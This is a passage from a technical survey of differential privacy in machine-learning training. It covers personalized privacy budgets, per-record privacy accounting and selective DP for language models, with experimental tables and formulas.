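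A higher threshold means less noise but more discarded records. Jorgensen and colleagues illustrate this by counting the people in a group of 200 who have a trait shared by 10% of the group. In their example, 130 people want ε = 0.1 and 70 accept ε = 1. The table gives their results for two thresholds. The row for *t* = 0.1 is the uniform policy, calculated with the same formulas.

| Threshold *t* | Chance that a cautious person's record stays | Squared error from sampling | Squared error from noise | Total |
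|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 47.5% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 6.1% | 150 | 2 | 152 |

Personalized budgets can halve the error here, but the same formula works poorly at the larger budgets common in deep learning. With conversations at ε = 1, web pages at ε = 8 and a threshold of 8, only about one conversation in 1,700 would stay in the training set, which is almost the same as leaving them all out. Lowering the threshold to 2 would keep 27% of the conversations, but it would also reduce the web pages' budget to 2, and the developer would lose most of the benefit of their looser budget.

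### Teachers that vote

Mühl and colleagues brought personalized budgets to machine learning by adapting PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). In PATE, the developer divides the private data among many teacher models, which vote on the right label for each item in a public, unlabelled dataset. The developer adds noise to the vote counts to protect the private data, trains a student model on the newly labelled public items, and releases only the student. Every vote uses some of the budget, so the budget limits how many labels the teachers can produce.

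Upsampling, one of the two personalized versions, gives records with larger budgets to several teachers instead of one. In the other, weighting, each teacher trains on records that share a budget, and the votes of teachers with larger budgets count more.

Three groups, making up 34%, 43% and 23% of the records, had privacy budgets of 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary PATE had to stop when it reached the strictest budget, after producing 365 labels for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Upsampling produced 1,333 labels and weighting 1,312, with about the same accuracy. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ordinary PATE produced 90 labels, upsampling 394 and weighting 409.

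Voting suits tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as recognizing the ten digits, but it is less clear how it would work for a model that writes text. Even on image classification, Boenisch and colleagues later got more accurate models by modifying DP-SGD instead, although they ran PATE without some known improvements to the student's training.

### IDP-SGD: changing how often a record takes part

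Boenisch and colleagues introduced Individualized DP-SGD (IDP-SGD), which has two versions, Sample and Scale. Both group records by privacy budget and use settings that make every group use up its budget at the last training step.

Sample gives each group its own sampling rate *q*. All records share the same noise and number of steps, so any difference in their budgets must come from *q*. Because the bound on the Rényi loss, 2*Tq*²α/σ², depends on the square of *q*, a record with four times the Rényi budget can be sampled twice as often. For small budgets, four times the Rényi loss corresponds to roughly twice the ε, so the sampling rate is nearly proportional to ε.

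The algorithm finds the rates as follows:

1. It starts with the noise multiplier that ordinary DP-SGD would need for the strictest group.
2. For each group, it works out the sampling rate that would use up that group's budget by the end of training. The strictest group gets the ordinary rate and the others get higher ones, which makes the batches too large.
3. It lowers the noise multiplier slightly and recalculates the rates, all of which fall.
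4. It repeats this until the average rate, weighted by the size of the groups, gives the intended batch size.

The improvement in accuracy comes from the lower noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, ordinary DP-SGD at ε = 1 used a sampling rate of 2% and a noise multiplier of 3.29. With budgets of 1, 2 and 3, Sample used sampling rates of 1.2%, 2.2% and 3.1% and reduced the noise multiplier to 1.97. Compared with ordinary DP-SGD, the records with the strictest budget were sampled about 40% less often, and the noise was about 40% lower.

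Jorgensen and colleagues' mechanism samples records once and permanently discards the rest. Sample draws again at every training step, so even a record with a strict privacy budget has many chances to be included, though it may never be used if its sampling rate is extremely low. That rate also depends on other people's budgets, a dependence that *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) treats as a vulnerability to collusion.

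### IDP-SGD: changing how much a record can contribute

Scale uses the same sampling rate for every record but varies the clipping norm, which changes the noise relative to each record's influence. DP-SGD adds noise once per step to the sum of all the gradients, so it cannot directly give one record more noise than another. The developer could put each group in separate batches, but that would lose much of the privacy benefit of sampling from the whole dataset. If the noise stays the same and a record's clipping norm is halved, the noise doubles relative to the most that record can contribute.

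Let *w<sub>p</sub>* be the share of records in group *p*, and σ<sub>*p*</sub> the noise multiplier that the group's budget requires. To keep the average clipping norm at its default value *C*, Scale sets the shared noise multiplier and the groups' clipping norms to

$$\sigma_{\text{scale}}=\left(\sum_p \frac{w_p}{\sigma_p}\right)^{-1},\qquad C_p=C\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{scale}}}{\sigma_p}.$$

Suppose the three groups need noise multipliers of 3, 1.5 and 1.

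| Share of records | Noise multiplier needed | Share divided by multiplier | Clipping norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 3 | 0.113 | 0.53 *C* |
| 43% | 1.5 | 0.287 | 1.06 *C* |
| 23% | 1 | 0.230 | 1.59 *C* |

The third column adds up to 0.63, so the shared multiplier is 1/0.63 ≈ 1.59. The noise added at each step has a standard deviation of 1.59*C*, compared with 3*C* if every record had the strictest budget. The strictest group has a clipping norm of 0.53*C*, so its own noise multiplier is 1.59/0.53 = 3, as required.

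How much Scale helps depends on how many records are strict. In a training set with only two groups, conversations that need a noise multiplier of 3 and web pages that need 1, the shared multiplier falls from 3 to 1.07 if conversations make up 10% of the records, but only to 2.5 if they make up 90%. Scale therefore reduces noise most for a developer with a huge public corpus and a few private conversations. But that developer could also get the multiplier down to 1 by dropping the conversations, so whether Scale is worth using depends on how much the conversations improve the model.

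A higher clipping norm also makes no difference to a record whose gradients never reach the default norm. This might be true of a plainly written web page that the model predicts well. The page would benefit from the lower noise but would contribute no more than before.

*INO-SGD* (2026), a later paper on the uneven performance that personalized budgets can cause, covers both methods with one bound, 2*Tq*²*C*²α/σ². Each data owner has a separate sampling rate *q* and clipping norm *C*, and σ is the absolute size of the noise. Halving either *q* or *C* has the same effect on the bound, so a developer can also combine the two methods. When Boenisch and colleagues tried mixtures on MNIST, accuracy rose slightly and steadily as the mix shifted from Scale to Sample.

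### How much accuracy separate budgets gained

Boenisch and colleagues compared IDP-SGD with ordinary DP-SGD at the strictest budget. The groups in this table always make up 34%, 43% and 23% of the records, strictest first, and accuracies are percentages.

| Data and model | Task | Budgets | DP-SGD | Sample | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small image network | Digits | 1, 2, 3 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
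| SVHN, small image network | House numbers | 1, 2, 3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small image network | Photos | 1, 2, 3 | 52.8 | 57.9 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Photos | 5, 7.5, 10 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| SNLI, BERT | Whether one sentence follows from another | 5, 7.5, 10 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 76.5 |
| IMDB, word-embedding model | Film reviews | 5, 7.5, 10 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Surnames, character-level network | Language of a surname | 1, 2, 3 | 60.9 | 65.6 | 66.0 |

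IDP-SGD did better in every row, but the improvement for BERT, the only pretrained language model, was small. Sample added 0.2 points, about as much as the results varied from run to run, and Scale added 0.6. The larger gains, of about five points, were all with budgets of 1, 2 and 3. At ε = 5 the baseline already has much less noise, so there is less to gain from reducing it. The rows also differ in their data and models, so we can't tell from them whether the budgets are the reason.

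Tuning explains part of the gain on CIFAR-10. The researchers chose new learning rates and clipping norms for IDP-SGD and roughly doubled the number of passes through the data. When they kept the settings that worked best for DP-SGD, accuracy rose only from 52.8% to 54.9%. The comparison in the table is still reasonable because they tuned the baseline too. They didn't retune for BERT, so its small gain might have been larger if they had.

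Stricter preferences also reduced the benefit. When 54% of the CIFAR-10 records had a budget of 1, 37% had 2 and only 9% had 3, Sample reached 56.8% and Scale 56.7%.

Even people in the strictest group could benefit from other people's looser budgets. On MNIST, with the same 54–37–9 split, the model trained with Sample classified the ε = 1 records with 97.4% accuracy. With ε = 1 for every training record, accuracy was 95.4% for a model trained only on that group's records and 96.6% for one trained on the whole dataset.

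### Random budgets are the easy case

In nearly all of these experiments, Boenisch and colleagues assigned the budgets at random. The strictly protected records were therefore much like the others, and the model could learn from a loosely protected photo of a cat whatever it failed to learn from a strictly protected one. But if private conversations in a mixed training set have strict budgets and public web pages have loose ones, the strictly protected records differ from the others in subject and style.

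One experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests what might happen. The researchers gave nine of the ten classes a budget of 2 and varied the budget of the remaining class. The table shows the accuracy on the class with the varied budget, for three choices of that class.

| Class with its own budget | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 25.8% | 55.2% | 67.8% |
| Cats | 6.7% | 32.6% | 52.9% |
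| Ships | 37.4% | 68.5% | 77.4% |

With a privacy budget of 1 for cats, the model recognized fewer of them than random guessing would have. Its accuracy on the other nine classes rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Alaggan and colleagues had similarly found that the group of users with the strictest privacy guarantees got the worst results.

Giving conversations about illness a much stricter budget than everything else might make the model noticeably worse at talking about illness. That may be acceptable if public medical pages contain the same information, but less so if the developer wanted the conversations for something the web lacks. The main results for IDP-SGD don't show which outcome is more likely, because the budgets were assigned at random and so didn't single out any topic.

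### Whether attackers notice the difference

A stricter budget should also make a record harder to detect. Boenisch and colleagues tested this with LiRA on models trained with Sample. They used 25,000 CIFAR-10 photos for each model, half with ε = 10 and half with ε = 20, and trained 512 models for the attacker to learn from.

They measured the attack by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5, and the attack reached 0.537 for records with ε = 10 and 0.581 for those with ε = 20. When they repeated the attack on several models, the two groups' scores differed significantly for four out of five.

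The budgets made a modest difference in the expected direction. Under the formal guarantee, an attacker's odds could grow about 22,000 times as much at ε = 20 as at ε = 10, but in practice the attack did little better than guessing on either group. However, an average over 12,500 records can hide a few that are much easier to detect, and the experiment used photos rather than text.

### Who sets the budgets

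Few people could say whether they would prefer ε = 2 or ε = 3. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest offering levels such as low, medium and high, and having an expert set the value of ε for each. Mühl and colleagues would have a regulator or an ethics committee set the values and make sure that even the lowest level offers real protection. They also worry that a company might nudge people into accepting less privacy than they need.

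No one has yet tested the method on people's real choices. Boenisch and colleagues couldn't find a suitable dataset with both sensitive data and its owners' privacy preferences, so they simulated the preferences. Their 34–43–23 split comes from the 2004 poll, by way of Alaggan and colleagues. People's attitudes to online shopping and early social networks may not be much of a guide to what they would want for their conversations with a chatbot.

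Budgets can also serve purposes unrelated to the owners' wishes. In another experiment, Boenisch and colleagues adjusted the budgets of the ten MNIST digits until the model recognized them about equally well. Images of ones ended up with ε = 0.5 and images of nines with ε = 6.1. The adjustment reduced the gap between the best- and worst-recognized digits from 2.0 points to 0.4. If each image had belonged to a different person, some people would have had far less privacy than others only because nines are harder to recognize.

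Developers often can't ask the owner of each record in a mixed training set to choose its budget. They can ask chatbot users for a preference at sign-up, but they can't ask everyone who wrote a web page. They would probably set budgets by source or by content instead. Jorgensen and colleagues assume that budgets are public and reveal nothing about the data, which is plausible for a preference stated at sign-up but not for a budget based on what someone wrote.

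A developer could also measure the risk instead of asking about it. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, tried this in federated learning, where participants train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of data. They divided 50,000 synthetic cancer records by country to imitate ten hospital networks. Each network first made details such as age less precise until every patient matched at least four others on the details an attacker might know. In a group of five matching patients, an attacker has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one. The network's re-identification risk is the average of these chances over all its groups, and a network with twice the average risk would get twice the average noise.

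The ten networks had almost the same risk, between 0.117 and 0.121, so their noise differed by only about 4%. The model's average error in predicting a severity score was 0.836 with individual noise levels and 0.847 with a common one. Each figure varied by about 0.27 from run to run, so the difference means very little. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García didn't work out ε for any network and left that for future work. The approach would also be hard to apply to conversations, which have no columns for age and sex that a program could use to count people with matching values.

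### Little work on models that write text

In the IDP-SGD experiments, BERT classifies pairs of sentences, so the results don't show how personalized budgets affect a model that generates text. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from training a generative language model with IDP-SGD. Recent work on private fine-tuning still tends to use one budget for every record. *DP-SelFT* (2026) and *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) both define their guarantees this way.

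Most of the related work is in federated learning, where each participant has a budget, rather than each record. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (2025) adapts Sample so that participants with looser budgets take part more often. *WinFLoRA* (2026) covers participants with different levels of privacy who fine-tune language models together.

Sarwar and Roy Dipta (2025) describe the closest published case for generated text in *FedMentor*. They fine-tuned language models of 350 million to 1.7 billion parameters on three collections of social media posts about mental health, treating each collection as one participant. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Posts about feeling like a burden or not belonging got a budget of 0.5, posts about stress got 2.0, and posts about general well-being got 1.5.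 Each participant added noise in inverse proportion to its budget before sending its update.

Sarwar and Roy Dipta chose these budgets by judging whole collections, and their choices were not entirely consistent. They gave the stress posts a looser budget than the well-being posts, despite rating the stress posts as more sensitive.

They report that the text was about as good as without noise. However, 99.7% of the smallest model's outputs counted as non-toxic with one budget of 1.0 for everybody, slightly more than the 97.3% with separate budgets. This comparison doesn't measure privacy, and it is unreliable even for toxicity, because another experiment listed with the same three separate budgets reached only 75.3%.

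The privacy guarantee is also doubtful. The published training algorithm has no clipping step, so nothing limits how far a single post can move an update. Without that limit, the noise can't guarantee any particular ε. The server also lowers the noise when text quality drops too far. Privacy losses add up over the eight rounds of training, but Sarwar and Roy Dipta didn't calculate the total or test the models with privacy attacks.

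## Measuring how much privacy each record lost

Someone must choose personalized budgets before training, whereas individual accounting calculates each record's privacy loss from what happened during training. The usual calculation assumes that a record's gradient reaches the clipping norm every time the record is used, although many gradients are shorter. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, use the example of publishing a neighbourhood's average income. Removing a resident who earns about the average barely changes the published figure, so that resident loses very little privacy. By the same reasoning, a record that barely changes the model has lost less privacy than the most influential record could.

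### Why short gradients cost so little

When a training step uses every record, the Rényi loss of a record with clipped gradient *g* is

$$\rho=\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|g\|}{C}\right)^2 ,$$

where *C* is the clipping norm and σ the noise multiplier. The loss grows with the square of the gradient's length, so a record at a fifth of the clipping norm loses a twenty-fifth as much as one that reaches it.

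In the earlier example of 100 steps with a noise multiplier of 20, the worst-case ε is about 2.5. If a record's gradient norm stayed at a fifth of the clipping norm throughout, its total Rényi loss would be α/200 instead of α/8, and its ε would be about 0.48. This is roughly a fifth of the worst case because ε grows approximately with the square root of the Rényi loss.

If each training step uses a random sample of the records, the developer has to compute the privacy loss numerically. A record whose gradient norm is a fifth of the clipping norm then loses as much privacy as a record at the full clipping norm would with five times the noise.

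A record's gradient at step 50 depends on the model at that point, and therefore on the random noise in the first 49 steps. This means the record's losses are unknown in advance, but the standard rule for adding up Rényi losses assumes a fixed limit for each step. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways, which give different guarantees.

### The loss of one record in one dataset

*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) measures the privacy loss of a particular record in a particular dataset. Personalized DP also gives each record its own ε, but that ε must hold whatever the other records are. Per-instance DP compares only two datasets, the actual one and the same dataset with the record removed (or added, if it wasn't there). The largest per-instance loss over all possible records and datasets is the ε of ordinary DP.

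Wang describes how an algorithm with a worst-case ε of 10 could have a privacy loss of 0.1 on a well-behaved dataset. In linear regression, a record's privacy loss depends on how unusual its inputs are and how badly a model fitted to the other records predicts its output.

Wang does not propose this as a replacement for DP. A per-instance loss depends on the whole dataset, so the developer should keep it confidential, even from the people who contributed the data. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, show how disclosing a loss can reveal the data, using a version of the measure that also depends on the actual output. Suppose a hospital counts its patients with a certain disease, adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, and publishes 46.3. If an outsider who knows she isn't in the data learns that her own loss was 0.058, she can use their formula to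 narrow the true count to either 40 or 51.6. The count must be a whole number, so it is 40.

Redberg and Wang therefore add noise to the privacy losses before publishing them. Their method produces a function that anyone can apply to their own data to estimate their privacy loss. It works for convex problems such as logistic regression. Yu and colleagues point out that for a neural network, knowing the dataset isn't enough to determine a record's privacy loss, because the gradients also depend on the path training took.

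### Retiring records that have spent their budget

Feldman and Zrnic track each record's loss during training and stop using the record before it exceeds a common limit *B*. At every step, their procedure does the following:

1. It computes how much each record would lose by taking part, given the current model.
2. It leaves out any record whose running total would exceed *B*.
3. It runs the step on the remaining records and adds the new losses to their totals.

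This rule is a Rényi filter. Feldman and Zrnic proved that the whole procedure has a Rényi loss of at most *B*, even though the losses at each step depend on earlier noise. Their proof compares the probability of the outcomes so far on two neighbouring datasets, *D* and *D′*. Writing *a* for those outcomes and ρ₁, ρ₂, … for the losses at each step, it follows the quantity

$$M_t=\left(\frac{\Pr[a\mid D]}{\Pr[a\mid D']}\right)^{\alpha}e^{-(\alpha-1)(\rho_1+\dots+\rho_t)} .$$

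This product starts at 1, and its expected value under *D′* never increases between steps. The losses add up to at most *B*, so the expected value of the first factor is at most *e*^{(α−1)*B*}, which is what a Rényi loss of *B* means.

The loss in the first step of the procedure has to be the worst case over all datasets that contain the record. A per-instance loss would not work, because it depends on the other records. The woman's conversation could then affect everyone else's running totals, and so when their records retired, which means it could keep leaking information after its own retirement.

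In gradient descent, the filter gives each record an allowance of squared gradient length. If standard training would last *k* steps with clipping norm *C*, the allowance is *kC*². A record whose gradient always reaches the clipping norm uses this up in *k* steps, while one whose gradient stays at a fifth of the norm could last for 25*k* steps. Any gain in accuracy comes from these extra steps. But as records use up their allowances and drop out, the sum of the gradients shrinks while the noise stays the same, so at some point further training makes the model worse.

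*Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) also notes that a Rényi filter generally has to fix the order α before it starts, whereas ordinary accounting can choose the best α at the end. With Gaussian noise and no sampling, this restriction doesn't affect when a record retires.

*Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela, 2022) presents a filter that avoids some of the looseness of Rényi DP's bounds. Gaussian DP compares the outcomes on neighbouring datasets to two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are a distance μ apart. The squares of the μ's add up over the steps, so the filter works much like a Rényi filter. In one of Feldman and Zrnic's settings, it allowed 495 steps instead of 420 at the same ε of 0.8. The improvement comes from tighter arithmetic, so a developer could also get it without individual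 accounting.

### How much accuracy the filter gains

Feldman and Zrnic tested their filter on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained with private gradient descent, using the whole training set in every step instead of sampling from it as DP-SGD does. The accuracies below are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

| ε | Clipping norm | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
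| 0.3 | Well tuned | 93.29 | 93.64 |
| 0.5 | Well tuned | 94.62 | 94.90 |
| 1.0 | Well tuned | 96.25 | 96.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times larger | 84.47 | 92.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times larger | 92.07 | 94.30 |
| 1.0 | 2 times larger | 94.45 | 95.33 |

With good settings, the gains were smaller than the standard deviation between runs. At ε = 1 there was no gain, because the researchers saw little benefit in extra steps and added none. The filter helped much more when the clipping norm was too large. Careful tuning finds a clipping norm at which the difficult records use up their budgets by the end of training, so the filter adds little. The filter may be more useful in federated learning, where participants keep their own data and good settings are hard to find.

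Boenisch and colleagues combined the filter with personalized budgets by giving each record its own limit. They gave half the MNIST records ε = 0.30 and the other half 0.31. Accuracy was 94.16%, compared with 93.64% for the filter alone and 93.29% for private training without the filter.

That gain is surprisingly large for a small change in the budgets. In Feldman and Zrnic's well-tuned runs without the filter, accuracy rose by 1.33 points between ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.5. At that rate, adding 0.01 to half the budgets should improve accuracy by about 0.03 points, not 0.5. The two lower figures and their standard deviations exactly match Feldman and Zrnic's results, so Boenisch and colleagues probably compared their own runs with published ones. Differences in implementation or ordinary variation between runs may explain much of the gain.

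The filter can also make a model worse for some people. Koskela and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to predict which of 25 acute conditions a patient had. After 50 passes through the data, the filter began removing patients' records from training. Average privacy loss became more equal across patient groups, but the model's accuracy became less equal. Its test loss fell for the group it already handled best and rose for other groups.

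This makes sense because records with large gradients retire first, and the model often hasn't learned those records well. As training continues on the easier records, the model can forget what it learned from the others. Boenisch and colleagues add that the remaining records already have a low training loss, so training on them further can't improve the model much. In a mixed training set, an unusual private conversation might retire early while familiar web text remained.

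The filter by itself also doesn't give the conversation a stricter guarantee than the web pages, because both have the same limit, *B*. Records that lose little privacy at each step can just take part for longer under that limit.

### Measuring the losses of a finished run

Yu and colleagues leave DP-SGD as it is and measure what each record lost. Their definition, output-specific DP, restricts the usual inequality to a chosen set *A* of outcomes. For a record *x*, it requires that for every dataset *D* without *x*, with *D′* the same dataset plus *x*, and every subset *S* of *A*,

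$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon(A,x)}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta ,$$

and the same with *D* and *D′* exchanged. In DP-SGD, an outcome is the whole sequence of models that training passes through. Yu and colleagues choose *A* by fixing every model except the last at what training actually produced. This determines the record's gradient at each step, so they can add up its Rényi losses and convert the total to an ε.

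| Guarantee | Record | Other records | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DP | Any | Any | All |
| Personalized DP | A given one | Any | All |
| Per-instance DP | A given one | The actual ones | All |
| Output-specific DP | A given one | Any | Those on the observed training path |

Taken literally, output-specific DP guarantees very little. Any one path through thousands of noisy steps has a probability far below δ, so the inequality would hold for it at any ε. The ε computed for a record is better understood as the ε it would have had if each step had been certain to start from the model that training actually reached. The filter's guarantee doesn't have this weakness, because it covers all the paths that training might take.

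An exact calculation needs the gradient norm of every record at every step. Yu and colleagues use two shortcuts to avoid this:

- They compute all the gradient norms only once every *K* steps and reuse them in between. A norm above *C* counts as *C*.
- They round each norm to the nearest hundredth of *C*. This leaves at most 100 different values, so they need to compute at most 100 Rényi losses.

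On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photos, rounding cut the time to compute Rényi losses from more than seven hours to under three seconds. These times cover 200 passes through the data and exclude computing the gradients.

The shortcuts make the results estimates, so Yu and colleagues compared them with the exact privacy losses of 1,000 records. The correlation was above 0.99, even when they refreshed the norms only every second pass. They also tried clipping each record's gradient to its most recently measured norm, which makes the calculation exact again because the gradient can't exceed the value used for accounting. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.1% to 74.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.26% to 97.17% on MNIST.

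### How much records actually lost

The results depend a great deal on the dataset. The table gives the ε below which a given share of the records fell.

| Dataset | 10% of records | 30% | Half | 70% | 90% | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.68 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

On MNIST, most records lost far less privacy than the bound allowed. An attacker who starts at even odds could become at most 92% confident at the bound of ε = 2.4, but only 61% confident at the median of 0.43. On CIFAR-10, about 35% of the records reached the bound, and even at the median of 6.7 an attacker could become more than 99% confident. Yu and colleagues suggest that gradients shrink faster on an easy task because the model soon fits most of the records.

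The clipping norm also affects these figures. In a test with a smaller network on CIFAR-10, nearly 70% of records reached the bound when the clipping norm was a tenth of the median initial gradient norm, compared with about 2% when it was 1.5 times the median. A larger clipping norm lowers individual privacy losses relative to the bound, but it also requires more noise at each step, which can reduce accuracy.

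Records that the model fitted badly lost the most privacy. On every dataset, the correlation between a record's ε and the logarithm of its final training loss was above 0.9. Cats, the CIFAR-10 class with the lowest test accuracy, had an average ε 44.2% higher than cars, the class with the highest. When the task was predicting gender from face photographs, the racial group with the lowest accuracy had an average ε 35.1% higher than the group with the highest.

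Giving such groups more weight in training might improve their accuracy, but it would increase their privacy losses further. Boenisch and colleagues found a similar trade-off with personalized budgets, where a stricter budget for cats made the model worse at recognizing them.

To see whether these differences matter in practice, Yu and colleagues ran a simple membership inference attack. When the model had been trained with DP, the attack did little better than guessing for any class. Without DP, it succeeded 79.7% of the time for cats and 61.4% for ships, the class with the lowest average ε. The individual privacy losses gave some indication of which classes would be at greater risk without DP, but the attack was too weak to confirm a difference in the private models.

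### Who may see the results

A record's ε depends on what the record contains, so a developer can't simply publish the full list of values. Yu and colleagues show that the developer may still tell each owner the value for their own record. This output-specific ε depends only on the owner's record and on the sequence of models, and the noise in training already protects everyone else's data in those models. Feldman and Zrnic say the same about the running totals in their filter. Wang's warning doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns per-instance loss, which depends on everybody's data.

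The developer can also publish summary statistics if they add noise to them. With an additional privacy loss of ε = 0.1, Yu and colleagues could report a median of 0.436 for MNIST when the true value was 0.431. They warn that telling people their individual losses could lead those with high values to ask for their data to be deleted, which could weaken the protection of the remaining records.

### Hard to learn is not the same as sensitive

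Individual accounting measures a record's influence on the model, not the harm its disclosure would do. The measured privacy loss could correctly be small for the woman's plainly worded conversation and large for the page of garbled product codes, so the developer couldn't tell from it which text needed more protection.

A low individual ε can also be misleading if the training set contains copies. Once a model has learned a repeated passage, each copy's gradient may become short, so each copy appears to lose little privacy. But the copies push the model in the same direction, so ten copies whose gradients are each a fifth of the clipping norm together push it by two clipping norms. In a step without sampling, their combined Rényi loss is four times the most that a single record could lose. A model might therefore recite a passage even though every copy had a small individual ε.

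### What this would cost for a language model

DP-SGD already computes the gradients of the records it samples, so measuring their norms adds little work. But exact accounting also requires the norms for the records it skips. An attacker doesn't know which records were skipped, so a skipped record's privacy loss still depends on the norm its gradient would have had. Feldman and Zrnic conclude that, with individual accounting, DP-SGD takes at least as much computation per step as training on the whole dataset.

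Exact accounting would take too much computation for a model like VaultGemma. Its training set had about 12.7 billion sequences and each step used about 518,000, so exact accounting would require roughly 24,500 times as many gradients per step. Refreshing the norms once per pass through the data would take far less computation. VaultGemma trained for about four passes, so four refreshes would roughly double the total computation. Three refreshes per pass, as in Yu and colleagues' main experiments, would roughly quadruple it.

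The estimates might also be less accurate. Yu and colleagues trained for 100 to 300 passes, so they could measure each record many times. With one refresh per pass, VaultGemma's developers would have measured each sequence about four times, and its gradient could change considerably between measurements. Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations would be a more practical place to start, since computing all their gradients takes far less computation.

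Some recent research applies filters to language models that have already been trained. *Private-RAG* (2025) discusses individual filters for answering many questions from private documents. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) extends Feldman and Zrnic's proof to prompts that contain private examples. These methods limit what a system reveals when it answers queries, but they don't measure how much privacy a conversation lost during training.

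The training experiments with images and hospital records don't show how privacy loss would vary between records in a language model. Text may be more like CIFAR-10 than MNIST. Even a good language model can't predict every next word, so many sequences could keep producing gradients that reach the clipping norm, and individual accounting would then give privacy losses close to the worst-case bound.

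## Protecting only the sensitive parts of a text

Most of the words in the woman's conversation about her diagnosis are harmless. She greets the chatbot, describes her job and asks how to word an email. She may only need to keep her name, her employer and the diagnosis private, but DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide the whole conversation. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021) argue in *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* that private information is usually sparse in text, so most of this noise is unnecessary. In "My SSN is 123-45-6789", only the Social Security number is secret, and the rest is ordinary English that a model should learn.

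How much of a text is sensitive depends on what counts as private. When Shi and colleagues marked every digit in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the marks covered 2.8% of the tokens. Marking names, addresses, phone numbers and order numbers in simulated customer-service chats covered 18.3%, and some stricter rules mark nearly half of a text. Even if a program marks the right words, which is itself a hard problem, training methods differ in how they use the marks and in what they can guarantee.

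### Selective DP

The marking rule, which Shi and colleagues call a policy function, labels each token in a record as private or public. Neighbouring datasets differ in a whole record under ordinary DP, but only in the private tokens of one record under selective DP. For example, replacing "My ID is 123" with "My ID is 456" in a dataset produces a neighbour, but changing "Hello there" to "Hi there" doesn't, because neither greeting contains anything private. A training algorithm satisfies selective DP if the inequality that defines ordinary DP holds for every pair of these neighbours.

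That is far fewer pairs of datasets than ordinary DP covers, so selective DP gives a weaker guarantee. An attacker who knew the rest of the woman's conversation would learn little from the model about which diagnosis she named. But selective DP does not limit what the model reveals about the public words, or about whether her conversation was in the training set. If she also mentions her insulin and nobody marked that word as sensitive, the model may learn it without any noise.

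The written definition is looser than these examples because it doesn't require the public tokens to match, and an appendix allows them to differ arbitrarily. The proof fails when they differ, because it assumes that training on public tokens causes no privacy loss. That is true only if those tokens are identical in both datasets. Otherwise, the noise-free updates would reveal which dataset the model came from.

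The first algorithm for selective DP, Selective-DPSGD, works on recurrent neural networks. These are an older kind of language model that reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of it called the hidden state. The algorithm splits each text into alternating runs of public and private tokens, then updates the model without noise on the public runs and with DP-SGD on the private ones. After each private run, it also clips and adds noise to the hidden state, which would otherwise carry private information into the next public run.

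On WikiText-2, a small network reached a perplexity of 61 without DP, 306 with DP-SGD at ε = 4.89 and 160 with Selective-DPSGD at ε = 4.91. The gain from Selective-DPSGD was smaller on the customer-service chats, where more of the tokens were private. Perplexity there was 3.1 without DP, 11.8 with DP-SGD and 10.4 with Selective-DPSGD.

### Fine-tuning twice

Shi, Shea and colleagues (2022), in *Just Fine-tune Twice*, brought selective DP to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Their method, JFT, has two phases:

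1. Replace every private token with a mask and fine-tune the model on the redacted text without noise.
2. Fine-tune the resulting model on the original text with DP-SGD.

If the redaction removes every private token, two selective neighbours are identical after redaction, so the first phase causes no privacy loss under selective DP. If the second phase also satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, then JFT as a whole satisfies selective DP with the same ε and δ. It does not satisfy ordinary DP, because the first phase trains on the public tokens without added noise. Shi and colleagues warn that a selective ε of 1 cannot be ranked against an ordinary ε of 2, although the 2021 paper treated the two as comparable.

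The theorem also requires the second phase's ε to cover replacing one record with another, because changing a private token replaces a record. If the ε of 2.6 covers only adding or removing a record, the selective ε may be twice as large, 5.2.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and on ABCD, a set of customer-service dialogues, using four rules for marking tokens. The table shows the share of tokens each rule marked and the perplexity after each phase, at a stated ε of 2.0 to 2.7.

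| What the rule marks | WikiText-2: share | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | ABCD: share | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, organizations, dates, places | 11.3% | 22.5 | 21.9 | 2.7% | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| All 18 types of named entity | 16.4% | 24.3 | 22.6 | 3.1% | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Also pronouns, subjects and objects | 34.8% | 37.9 | 25.6 | 22.3% | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Also verbs | 45.0% | 54.3 | 27.2 | 28.6% | 65.5 | 12.9 |

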